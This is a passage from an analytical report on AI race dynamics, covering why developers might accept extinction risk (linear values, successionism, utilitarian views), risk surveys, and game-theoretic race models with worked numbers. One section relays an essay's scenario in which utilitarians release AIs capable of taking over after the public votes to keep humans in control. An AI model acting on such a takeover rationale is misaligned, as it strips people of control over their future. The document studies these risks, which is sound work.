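People may also take bold career risks for reasons other than linear returns to resources. A founder who overestimates the chance of success may take a terrible bet even with concave values. A commenter on *Superintelligence 28* cites Stalin, Hitler and Mao as evidence that people with an instinct for domination reach the top and will do anything to stay there. But a dictator who expects to die if he loses office has a strong reason to cling to power even if he has no interest in ruling a second country.

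A company may treat money linearly even if none of its owners do. Shareholders who own small parts of many companies want each one to maximise its expected profit, because gains at one offset losses at another. This reasoning doesn't apply to extinction, which would destroy every company and kill every shareholder at once.

Linear values could matter even if they are rare. If one leader in twenty held them, there would be a 23% chance that at least one of five competing projects had such a leader. Whether that leader could act on those values would depend on boards, investors and governments.

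### Other reasons to build dangerous AI

Someone can race to build advanced AI without valuing resources linearly. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), a post on Vitalik Buterin's blog, criticises a strategy that the blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep available. Under this "plan C", AI companies that care about safety would build dangerous AI as fast as they could, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals overtook them. The post argues that this is effectively the same plan as open nationalism, since in both cases people who think they are the good guys accelerate so that the bad guys don't get there first.

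Someone with wholly satiable values could favour plan C. They would only need to believe that rivals would use advanced AI badly or would be more likely to cause a catastrophe. Plan C's supporters also assume that others would keep racing without them, whereas the linear-value actor in the opening example turns down a trustworthy deal.

Fear of death is another motive. Bostrom and colleagues observe that superintelligence might soon lead to technology that ends biological ageing. People who care mainly about their own survival, or their family's, may therefore want superintelligence to arrive in time to save them. An elderly person could accept a sizeable risk of extinction even with no interest in other galaxies. People who care little about their own distant future might instead postpone the risk until they were close to death.

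Money and career can also keep people at AI companies. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) criticizes effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, for growing too close to AI companies and for being too open to handing the future to AI. Only the second criticism could involve valuing resources without limit, because the first describes a conflict of interest, which takes no more than an ordinary wish to keep a good job.

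### The charge against utilitarians

The September 2026 essay in AI Frontiers on "suicidal compassion" makes the most direct case that people with such values already have influence over AI. It argues that sentient AIs could become far more numerous than humans and might get more pleasure from each unit of energy. Giving resources to AIs would then be the most efficient way to increase total welfare, and every star reserved for humans would leave total welfare lower than it could have been.

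The essay describes a scenario in which the public votes to limit AIs' power and keep humans in control. Utilitarians who believed that AIs shared their values might see this as locking in a much worse future, and release AIs capable of taking over. They could not be sure that humanity would survive, but might think the risk worth taking. The essay acknowledges that perhaps none of the people it discusses would endorse human extinction. But it warns that nobody can control outcomes precisely, so a person who wants both human survival and a universe full of happy minds may have to risk one for the other.

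The essay's account of what linear values can imply is sound, but its evidence about who holds them is weaker. It asserts that a large fraction of people in AI development are utilitarians or lean that way, yet much of its support consists of marriages, shared houses and past links to effective altruism. Such links do not establish what anyone would do when offered a deal.

It also criticises a paper by Shulman and Bostrom that describes a compromise in which AIs receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. The essay compares the human share to a terrarium. But if 10^18 stars are within reach, 0.01% of them is about 12,000 for every person now living. People with satiable values could do very well under that arrangement if they could rely on it. The essay's more serious objection is that they might not be able to rely on it, because utilitarians forced to choose between humans and AIs would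 almost certainly choose AIs.

### Where the estimates come from

According to AI Frontiers, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that about 5% of AI professionals accept human extinction because they think AI will be fitter for survival, and about 10% because they think it will be morally superior.

Critch's own post, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI*, is more tentative. Critch thinks that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, feel okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. Critch bases this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom said that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive. Critch did not draw a sample or ask everyone the same question, and people who talk to a researcher worried about extinction may not be typical. If the two estimates in AI Frontiers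 describe separate groups, they add up to 15%, above the top of Critch's range.

The post calls the acceptance of machines as humanity's replacement "successionism" and describes several attitudes that can lead to it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* quotes one of them, "sacrificial transhumanism", the feeling that humanity is worth sacrificing for a transhumanist future. Another commenter argues that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most economic and political power. Critch worries that a small minority could gain power gradually as the economy comes to depend less on humans.

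Accepting extinction is also different from valuing resources linearly. In a discussion of *Alignment and succession*, a commenter imagines replacing every human with a copy of the AI model Claude 3 Opus. Someone who wanted this, and was content with a few billion copies on one planet, would be a successionist with satiable values. A person who wanted as many humans as possible on as many worlds as possible would have linear values but regard replacement by AI as a disaster. Critch's figure mainly concerns how highly developers value a future without humans, so we can't tell from it how many of them would refuse a tenth of the universe.

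### Would utilitarians really take the gamble?

Many people with broadly utilitarian ethics work hard to prevent extinction. On their view, if the future could contain 10^35 lives, losing it would be a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone now alive. Effective altruists held a debate week on whether the next funder or talented person should work on preventing extinction or on improving the futures in which "we" survive.

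That debate is less reassuring for humans than it might seem. According to *Discussion Thread*, a page from the event, "we" meant all intelligent life originating on Earth, so "we" would survive even if happy AIs replaced humanity. The definition was this broad, it says, because most of the expected value probably lies in worlds with flourishing digital minds. AI Frontiers objects to this distinction between humanity's survival and "our" survival, which it traces to Bostrom's former institute in Oxford.

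A utilitarian would also accept less risk of catastrophe if they expected a rival to use the resources of space well. One who trusts ordinary human judgement therefore has little reason to gamble on total control, even if they value resources linearly.

Some utilitarians would also accept rules that limit what they may do to others. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI but would share the risk from it. Ordinary norms of fairness require that she share the benefits too. A utilitarian could follow such norms because cooperation usually produces better results, but someone who follows them only for that reason may abandon them when the potential gain is large enough.

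Doubt about utilitarianism itself may be a firmer restraint, depending on how a person handles it. Someone who is 60% confident in utilitarianism could multiply the value each theory assigns to an outcome by that theory's probability and add up the results. A theory on which 10^35 lives are at stake might then outweigh all the others. Bostrom and colleagues mention an alternative, the "moral parliament", in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain with one another. Most of the other delegates would try to protect the people now alive. Since that takes only a tiny part of the resources, the utilitarian delegates could agree while giving up little, unless protecting people meant abandoning the bid for everything else.

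### What surveys of risk can reveal

In an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo News, 53% of 1,770 American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Among respondents who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful.

Many AI researchers are worried too. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 people who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

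Developers give similar estimates and carry on working. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned probabilities of about 10–25% in interviews, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a researcher's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew public attention to such numbers. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% within a decade.

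These numbers measure how much danger people see, which may be much more than they would accept. A company head who puts the risk at 20% might believe it would fall only to 19% if their company stopped, because competitors would continue. By continuing, that person accepts one percentage point of added risk in return for whatever the company gains. Someone who thought stopping would remove the whole risk but continued anyway would be accepting all 20 points.

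A question about how much risk people would accept has to specify what they would gain. *Should we build ASI*, a web page about artificial superintelligence, describes a 90% chance of utopia and a 10% chance that every human dies. In the utopia, medicine has cured all diseases, people live as long as they want, and everyone is richer than the richest person alive today.

Even this question would not identify linear values. It lists only benefits that people want for themselves, so a seriously ill person with satiable wants, who would lose everything by waiting, could easily say yes. A patient actor with linear values might say no if it expected a slower project to reach the same future with a 2% risk, because it would lose only a few decades out of billions of years.

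A more revealing question would guarantee respondents a comfortable life whatever they chose, and offer them resources only for their moral aims. They might choose between 1,000 galaxies for certain and a 12% chance of 10,000. Losing would leave the galaxies empty and harm nobody, so aversion to extinction would not affect the answer. A linear-value actor would take this gamble, which is worth 1,200 galaxies on average, but would refuse it if the chance fell to 8%. It would make the same choices if the amounts were ten and a hundred galaxies, or a million and ten million.

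Answers to a hypothetical question about owning galaxies would be uncertain evidence, since nobody has experience of owning them and the choice has no real consequences for the person answering. Leaders of AI projects would also have reasons to hide linear values, because rivals, regulators and their own staff would trust them less if they admitted to having such values.

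## How does the standard model of an AI race treat risk-taking?

So far, this report has treated the risk of catastrophe as given when an actor decides whether to race. In a real race, the competitors influence that risk by choosing how careful to be, and a careful team may lose to a careless one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* calls the model foundational, and several later models extend it or change its assumptions.

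### Teams, scores and enmity

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a *capability*, which stands for its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a *safety level*, x, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability x and causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − x. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the winner switches its AI on.

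The subtraction puts capability and safety in the same units. One unit of capability gives a team the same advantage as going from full precautions to none. A team that leads by 0.2 in capability can therefore have a safety level up to 0.2 higher than its rival's without falling behind.

The model uses the same scale as before, with a team's own safe success worth 1 and a catastrophe 0. A rival's safe success is worth 1 − e, where e is the team's *enmity*, so e = 1 − v. Enmity runs from 0, for a team that doesn't mind who wins, to 1, for a team like the state in the opening example. Armstrong and colleagues exclude higher enmities, which would make v negative.

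Precautions only ever lower a team's score, but *Superintelligence 28* explains that teams still take them because a team that spends nothing on safety wins a world that is worth nothing. Such a team would often prefer a lower chance of winning a more valuable world. Each team's best balance between the two depends on what the others do, so Armstrong and colleagues look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of safety levels at which no team could do better by changing only its own.

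### Two teams that know each other's strength

In the simplest case, two teams both know that one leads the other in capability by d. If the leader chooses safety level x and wins, the trailing team's expected payoff is (1 − e)x, because the leader's AI works safely with probability x and is then worth 1 − e to the loser.

To overtake, the trailing team has to make up the gap by being less careful, so its safety level must be just under x − d. It then wins, and its AI works safely with a probability of almost x − d, which is also what overtaking is worth to it. The trailing team is content to stay behind as long as

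(1 − e)x ≥ x − d,

which simplifies to x ≤ d/e. The leader wants to win as safely as it can, so it takes as many precautions as this allows:

x = d/e, or 1 if d is greater than e.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the risk of catastrophe is 60%. The trailing team gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by losing, and could get no more than 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 by overtaking. With an enmity of 1, losing is worth nothing, so the trailing team would overtake whenever it could do so with any precautions left. The leader has to come down to 0.2, and the risk rises to 80%. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader takes full precautions and there is no risk at all. (These are the risks that the race produces, which may be higher or lower than the risks the teams would accept in preference to a deal.)

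With an enmity of 0.5, the leader ends up with an expected value of 0.4 and the trailing team with 0.2. Both would have done better by taking full precautions, which would have given them 1 and 0.5. But the trailing team could then drop its safety level to just under 0.8, win, and get almost 0.8 instead of 0.5. The leader could retake first place by slightly lowering its own safety level, the trailing team could do the same, and so on down to 0.4, where overtaking no longer raises the trailing team's expected value. Armstrong and colleagues call this a ratchet.

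Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, derived the same result as a special case of a more general model. They also found that, in equilibrium, the trailing team takes precautions at 1 − e times the leader's level. In the first example that is 0.2, so the two teams have equal scores and the leader would lose the lead if it became any more careful. In the second example the trailing team takes no precautions.

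### Number of teams and what they know

For larger races, the model gives each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, the differences in capability between teams tend to be large compared with what a team gains by skipping precautions. Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three cases. In the first, no team knows any capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. In the second, each team knows only its own capability, and in the third, every team knows everyone's. Putting numbers into their formulas gives the following risks of catastrophe.

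| Teams | Enmity | μ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity and a higher μ make the race safer in all three cases. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capabilities and μ is high. In that case, with μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five.

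Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows anything about capabilities. Each of the n teams then has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety level slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ. It gains xe each time the cut turns a loss into a win, where x is the safety level the teams share and e is their enmity. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the 1/n of cases it would have won anyway. The benefit and the harm balance when x = μ/(en), so with two teams and both μ and enmity at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5.

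A team that knows only its own capability can improve its prospects by adjusting how much risk it takes. A strong team can take precautions because it will probably win anyway, while a weak one has to take risks to compete. The winner is then careless only when every team is weak, which quickly becomes unlikely as μ grows. When all capabilities are public, the race is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close in capability, however strong they are. Public knowledge therefore tends to be the most dangerous condition when μ or enmity is high, although it can be safer than private knowledge when both are low.

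The finding about public knowledge depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues replaced it with a contest in which a higher score only improves the odds, by an amount that depends on the contest's *decisiveness*. In their simulation with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6, the level at which a lead of 0.2 in score gives a 77% chance of winning. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer, because teams that see they are far apart compete less, and close rivals gain less by cutting corners. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also finds that when teams can adjust their pace during the race, hidden capabilities make mutual restraint harder to sustain.

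Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its missile production without proving it. The US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States hurried to build more missiles. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only four missiles, while it had 40 itself. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a close rival, and it pushed the United States to speed up a satellite programme that President Eisenhower had not treated as urgent. These cases show that beliefs about a rival can change how hard a state races. They are weaker evidence about safety, since building more missiles or launching a satellite sooner is not the same as accepting a higher chance that the technology destroys everyone.

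### When the loser keeps a share

In this model, a team can choose only how careful to be. It cannot leave the race in return for a guaranteed share of the future, so it never has to choose between a certain tenth and a gamble for everything. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the race is worth 0.2 to the leader and nothing to the trailing team. If a team could leave on those terms, the trailing team would accept any guaranteed share. A leader with linear values would accept any guaranteed share above a fifth, so it would refuse a tenth.

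The model also doesn't include resources. It assigns numbers to three outcomes without explaining why a team's enmity is high or low. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe two possible reasons, which are rivalry and how bad it would be to lose. The United States accepted risks in building the atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would get there first, and it presumably would have been more careful in a race against Britain. Even bitter enemies are unlikely to take many risks in a race to build the next fighter jet, because coming second is only slightly worse than coming first. A strong fear of extinction lowers enmity, just as it raises v.

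How bad defeat is for a team depends on what it is left with and how much it would have valued the rest. In a small extension, which Armstrong and colleagues do not consider, the winner keeps a fraction 1 − g of all resources and leaves the loser the remaining share g, and both teams trust that this will happen. Each team cares only about its own resources, so its enmity would be 1 if the winner shared nothing.

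If u is the teams' utility function, a safe victory is worth u(1 − g), a safe defeat is worth u(g) and a catastrophe is worth 0. The trailing team now compares u(g)x, for staying behind, with u(1 − g)(x − d), for overtaking. Dividing both by u(1 − g) turns this into the original comparison, with an effective enmity of

1 − u(g)/u(1 − g).

The table shows the result when the loser keeps a tenth and the leader is ahead by 0.2.

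| Values | Worth of the loser's tenth compared with the winner's nine tenths | Effective enmity | Catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex (square of the share) | 1% | 0.99 | 80% |
| Linear | 11% | 0.89 | 78% |
| Concave (square root of the share) | 33% | 0.67 | 70% |
| Satiated at a tenth | 100% | 0 | 0% |

If the loser got no share, the risk would be 80% in every row. Leaving the loser a tenth eliminates the risk if a tenth is enough to satiate the teams, but it barely changes what teams do if they value resources linearly.

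Enmity measures how much of the value of winning a team loses if its rival wins instead. When the loser still gets some resources, concave values lower a team's effective enmity, because the first resources it receives add the most value. The team then has less reason to take risks to win, even though its opinion of its rival hasn't changed. Suppose the loser gets a tenth of all resources and the winner gets the rest. A losing team that values resources by their square root still gets a third of the value of winning, while one with linear values gets only a ninth. The linear team would need a quarter of all resources when it loses to be as cautious as the square-root team. If the loser gets half, effective enmity is zero whatever the shape of the values, because winner and loser receive the same.

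An observer could not easily tell whether two teams were cutting corners out of enmity or because they valued resources linearly, but the remedies would differ. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Two linear-value teams might be on excellent terms and still race hard if each wanted the galaxies for a different purpose. Agreeing on aims would help them because it raises v, but friendliness alone would not. If v rises from 0 to 0.3 and the loser gets no share, the risk falls from 80% to 71%. This is a larger drop than linear-value teams with a v of 0 would get from giving the loser a tenth of the resources. Both changes together lower the risk to about 67%.

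Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, had already shown that sharing the prize reduces effective enmity. In their model, companies share it by pledging to donate part of any enormous profits. The teams differ in how they view the causes that would receive the money, not in how quickly their own returns to resources diminish.

If the two teams have different values, the trailing team's values determine how much risk the leader takes. The leader can add precautions only up to the point where its rival would overtake it, so its own effective enmity does not appear in the formula. A satiable leader with a linear-value team just behind it runs the same 78% risk as a linear-value leader would. If the trailing team is satiable, even a linear-value leader can take full precautions.

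A satiable leader in that position would be happy to come second. If it could commit itself to full precautions, its linear-value rival would win with a safety level of almost 0.8, and the risk would be about 20%. But the model doesn't allow binding commitments. Once the rival had settled at 0.8, the leader could do better still by retaking first place with almost full precautions, and the teams would start cutting precautions to overtake each other again.

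### What a larger prize does to enmity

An online essay, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, argues that AI could expand resources so much that parties would have little reason to fight over their division. The argument relies on logarithmic values, for which every tenfold increase in resources is worth the same. If two parties each hold half of today's resources and the total grows a thousandfold, a party that keeps its half gains three tenfold increases, and one that ends with 90% gains about 3.3. Ending with 90% instead of half therefore makes the gain only about 9% larger, compared with about 80% larger under linear values.

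The same numbers can be put into the race model, assuming that each party considers a catastrophe no worse than staying at its present wealth. This assumption probably makes the parties too willing to gamble. If the loser keeps a tenth of the expanded total, its gain is worth 71% as much as the winner's. Effective enmity is then 0.29, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 produces a risk of 32%. If resources grow a millionfold, enmity falls to 0.15 and the risk disappears. The size of the prize still makes no difference to teams with linear or square-root values. For square-root teams, a tenth is always worth a third as much as nine tenths.

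The essay also acknowledges that the value people place on power over others remains a problem. A leader who wants to rule the rival will still want to even if both are rich.

### Does safety always cost speed?

The argument so far assumes that precautions slow a team down. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whose comments *Superintelligence 28* reproduces, doubts that they always do. Customers may reward companies that behave responsibly, and many developers care about safety for its own sake. If the field moves towards AI that works closely with people over long periods, safety and capability might reinforce each other. Brundage thinks the model is probably too simple to fit reality well and is mainly useful for probing assumptions and inspiring richer models.

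If complete precautions reduce capability by k units instead of one, the leader's safety level becomes d/(ke), up to a maximum of 1, where d is its lead and e is the enmity. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, lowering k from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 80% to 60%, and lowering it to 0.2 removes the risk. If precautions made a team faster, even a team that values resources linearly and has only contempt for its rival would take all of them.

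Research on current language models gives Brundage some support. Developers call the general ability a model can lose when they train it to behave safely an *alignment tax* or *safety tax*. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes studies that found such losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. In one experiment with a reasoning model, better safety came with a larger loss of general ability.

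Part of the loss seems to come from the training method. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) attributes it to the usual practice of making a model imitate whole answers it did not write, which disrupts its general reasoning. The paper's alternative corrects the model's own answers, focusing on the passages that matter for safety, and this improves the balance between safety and reasoning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation and safety failures, concludes that developers should measure safety and usefulness together rather than assume that improving one must reduce the other.

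But these studies mostly compare finished models, while the race model is about time. A developer that holds back a system for six months of testing loses six months even if the tests don't change its abilities. The better training methods therefore weaken the case that a trade-off is unavoidable, but they don't remove the trade-off between safety and speed, which matters most in a close race.

Advances in safety research might also fail to make a race safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a related model in which companies choose both how powerful and how safe to make their systems. After a breakthrough in safety research, a company could build the same system at a lower risk or a more powerful one at the old risk, and competition pushes it toward the more powerful one. Modeling Cooperation compares this to drivers who take more chances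 because they wear seat belts. In this model, safety research reliably lowers the risk only when companies are already building systems about as powerful as they can, so they have no room to use the improvement for more performance.

Another weakness of the model is that each team chooses its safety level only once. A reader commenting on *AI arms race* points out that a laboratory may become much more careful when its leaders realise their current work could kill everyone. The reader therefore distrusts the finding that teams are safer when they don't know their own progress, since knowing it might frighten them into caution.

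Letting teams wait also changes the effect of a close race. In the original model, a smaller lead always means more risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets states postpone deployment while they learn to make a technology safer. When hostility is only moderate, or the trailing state is far behind, that state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. When hostility is high and the trailing state is fairly close, it gambles on the risky technology to get ahead. In that case, the shared danger falls if the trailing state draws level.

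Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a catastrophe, although a losing team might cause one while testing an unfinished system. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk too, the race became more dangerous. Losers tend to be less careful than winners, and each team has less reason to take precautions when the outcome also depends on its rival's precautions.

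In the 2016 version of their paper, published in *AI & Society*, Armstrong and colleagues offered their results as a guide to safer AI development only if those results held in more realistic models. Some newer models change the choice competitors face. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* lets states pause instead of merely slowing down, while in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) competitors race however large the catastrophe would be.

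## Does the danger of a shared catastrophe restrain a race?

Nuclear deterrence works because a state that attacks expects to be destroyed in return. An AI catastrophe would also destroy whoever caused it, but recent models differ on whether fear of that would slow an AI race. In some of them, competitors with no particular interest in other galaxies race towards a disaster that they all want to avoid. If those models are right, actors can race recklessly without having linear returns to resources.

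### When the danger cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models the end of a race between two states, when either could deploy a powerful AI. The first to deploy is the leader, and pays a cost I. With probability π the AI is safe, and the leader gets a prize worth V, minus a share S that goes to the follower. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each state D. The expected payoffs are

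leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it disappears when a state subtracts one payoff from the other. The state prefers to lead whenever

(1 − 2S)πV > I.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, the follower gets none of it, deploying reduces the leader's payoff by 5, and the AI has a 60% chance of being safe. If a catastrophe reduces each state's payoff by 300, leading is worth 60 − 120 − 5 = −65 and following is worth −120. Both are worse than a world in which nobody deploys, which counts as 0, but leading is better than following by 55. If a catastrophe reduces each state's payoff by 3,000, leading is worth −1,145 and following is worth −1,200, so leading is still better by 55.

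The paper calls the range of prizes for which this happens the *suicide region*. When the damage from a catastrophe is set at 300, the region runs from a prize of about 8, where leading starts to beat following, to about 208, where deploying becomes worthwhile in itself. Raising the damage to 3,000 moves the upper end to about 2,008 and leaves the lower end unchanged. The states therefore deploy at an expected loss in many more cases, and the greater danger makes neither of them more careful. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) extends the model to any number of participants. If the winner takes everything, the region exists whenever the expected damage is above zero.

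In a nuclear stand-off, by contrast, a state that doesn't strike first normally survives, so waiting is worth about 0 instead of −120. With the other numbers unchanged, a first strike would be attractive only for a prize above 208. A more destructive war would raise that threshold.

The result therefore depends on what happens if a state waits. In the model, its rival deploys anyway, with an AI that is exactly as dangerous, so waiting protects nobody. Suppose instead, in an extension that the paper does not consider, that the rival deploys with probability q and that otherwise nobody does. With S at 0, the state prefers to lead only if

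πV − I > (1 − q)(1 − π)D.

If a catastrophe means a loss of 300, deploying is justified only if the state is at least 54% sure that its rival will deploy. With a loss of 3,000, the state must be at least 95% sure. So the size of the catastrophe matters again once holding back has some chance of preventing it.

The state's incentive to lead also depends on who it thinks is more careful. If it thinks its rival's AI has only a 50% chance of being safe, against 60% for its own, the advantage of leading rises from 55 to 85. If the loss from a catastrophe is 3,000, the advantage rises to 355. The paper calls this addition the "saviour premium". Because of it, greater danger can speed up a race between two states that each think they are the more responsible one. But if the state thought its rival's AI had an 80% chance of being safe, and the loss from a catastrophe were 300, it would rather follow.

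Sharing the prize can close the suicide region, but the follower's share has to be at least

(1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D].

This comes to 49% in the example and approaches one half as the catastrophe gets worse. The paper also considers making the leader post collateral, which it would forfeit if it deployed without independent safety certification. Removing the problem completely would take collateral worth twice each state's loss from a catastrophe, which the paper accepts nobody could pay. The paper places the current race between the United States and China inside the suicide region, but does not estimate the prize or the loss from a catastrophe for either country.

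### Racing for a prize that is not worth winning

The suicide region model takes the danger of the AI at deployment as given. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) lets firms influence that danger by dividing limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms compete, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so the technology arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, the expected value of success becomes negative for the firm that achieves it, yet the firms keep racing.

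For example, suppose that winning is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −3 to every firm. If three firms race and the risk is 20%, the winner can expect 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If five firms race and cut precautions until the risk is 30%, the winner can expect only 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. But a firm that lets another win can expect −0.9, so it still wants to be first. Dziuda explains in the Harris School of Public Policy's account of the research (2026) that a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

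The critical number also matters for policy. With fewer firms than this, giving each of them more resources can make the race safer, because they spend some of the extra on precautions. With more firms, extra resources make the race more dangerous. Firms in such a race may sincerely want rules that bind everyone. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, this could explain why some company leaders call for regulation while investing billions in development. If one firm can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too.

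*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a similar problem with three laboratories. A catastrophe at any of them leaves all three with nothing. If they survive, each has a business of equal value, and one also wins a prize worth three times as much, so the winner ends up with four times what each loser has. Arriving first doesn't guarantee the prize, but a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. The race begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing laboratories take 18 months to get from the first to the second, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the common limit on research that would be best for the three together, they take 69 months and the risk falls to 6%.

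The danger doesn't cancel out here, because each laboratory's own speed adds to it. But each laboratory counts only the third of that added danger that falls on itself. The risk would be 12% if the laboratories ignored the danger to others but had no prize to win by being fast, and 33% if they competed for the prize but counted all the danger from their own research. Competing for the prize while ignoring the danger to others produces a much higher risk than either does alone, because a laboratory that counts a third of the danger gives every advantage of speed three times as much weight relative to that danger.

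These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario, then set the strength of the competition so that the laboratories would choose to race at that pace. With the same settings, two laboratories would run a 53% risk and four an 81% risk.

The model also suggests why safety rules may do little if they don't limit speed. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, making every laboratory spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% lowers the risk from 75% to 54%. The laboratories respond by raising the share they spend on making AI more capable from 50% to 75%, which offsets some of the benefit.

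### When danger does slow a race

Competitors in these models choose a course only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and react to each other. Safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger arises only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

In one of their examples, safety advances at half the firms' top speed. A firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 when it advances at top speed and shrink at a rate of 1 when its rival does. If the effective rate of disaster is below 0.5, the firms race, because racing together pays better than waiting for safety to catch up. Between 0.5 and 1, there are two stable outcomes. Either both firms race or both move only as fast as safety allows, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 1, unconditional racing by both firms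 is no longer stable, because the leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, slowing down works because only the most advanced AI creates danger. A leader that doesn't let its AI's capabilities outpace safety protects both firms until its rival catches up. In the suicide region model, a state that waits protects nobody. Fudenberg and Koh count a disaster only as lost profits, so firms that also cared about other people's deaths would be easier to restrain.

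*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that each choose whether to race or pause. If a racing state wins, its AI has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a pausing state's AI is certain to be safe. A state that pauses can still win, but a racing rival is more likely to. In the paper's main setting, with two equally capable states, each has an even chance of winning if both make the same choice, and a state that races alone wins 82% of the time.

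Suppose the winner takes everything, a safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth −C. If a state's rival pauses, the state can expect 0.5 from pausing too and 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C) from racing, so pausing is better once C is above 1.6. If the rival races, pausing is better only once C is above 8.9, because the rival will probably win and may cause a catastrophe anyway. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, shows how these figures change.

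| Two equally capable states | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all; a lone racer wins 82% of the time | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all; a lone racer wins 68% of the time | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 0.3; a lone racer wins 82% of the time | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two figures, each state wants to match the other's choice. In the first row, a C of 8.9 means a v of about 0.9, so a state pauses regardless of what its rival does only if it thinks losing is far better than extinction.

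Unequal states can make opposite choices. Suppose the winner takes all and the stronger state would win 88% of the time if both chose alike. When C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the stronger state pauses and the weaker one races, which raises the weaker state's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The paper cites open letters, opinion polls and new AI safety institutes as signs that governments see a rising C. These are evidence of growing concern, but a government can be very worried about losing control of AI and still worry more about its rival.

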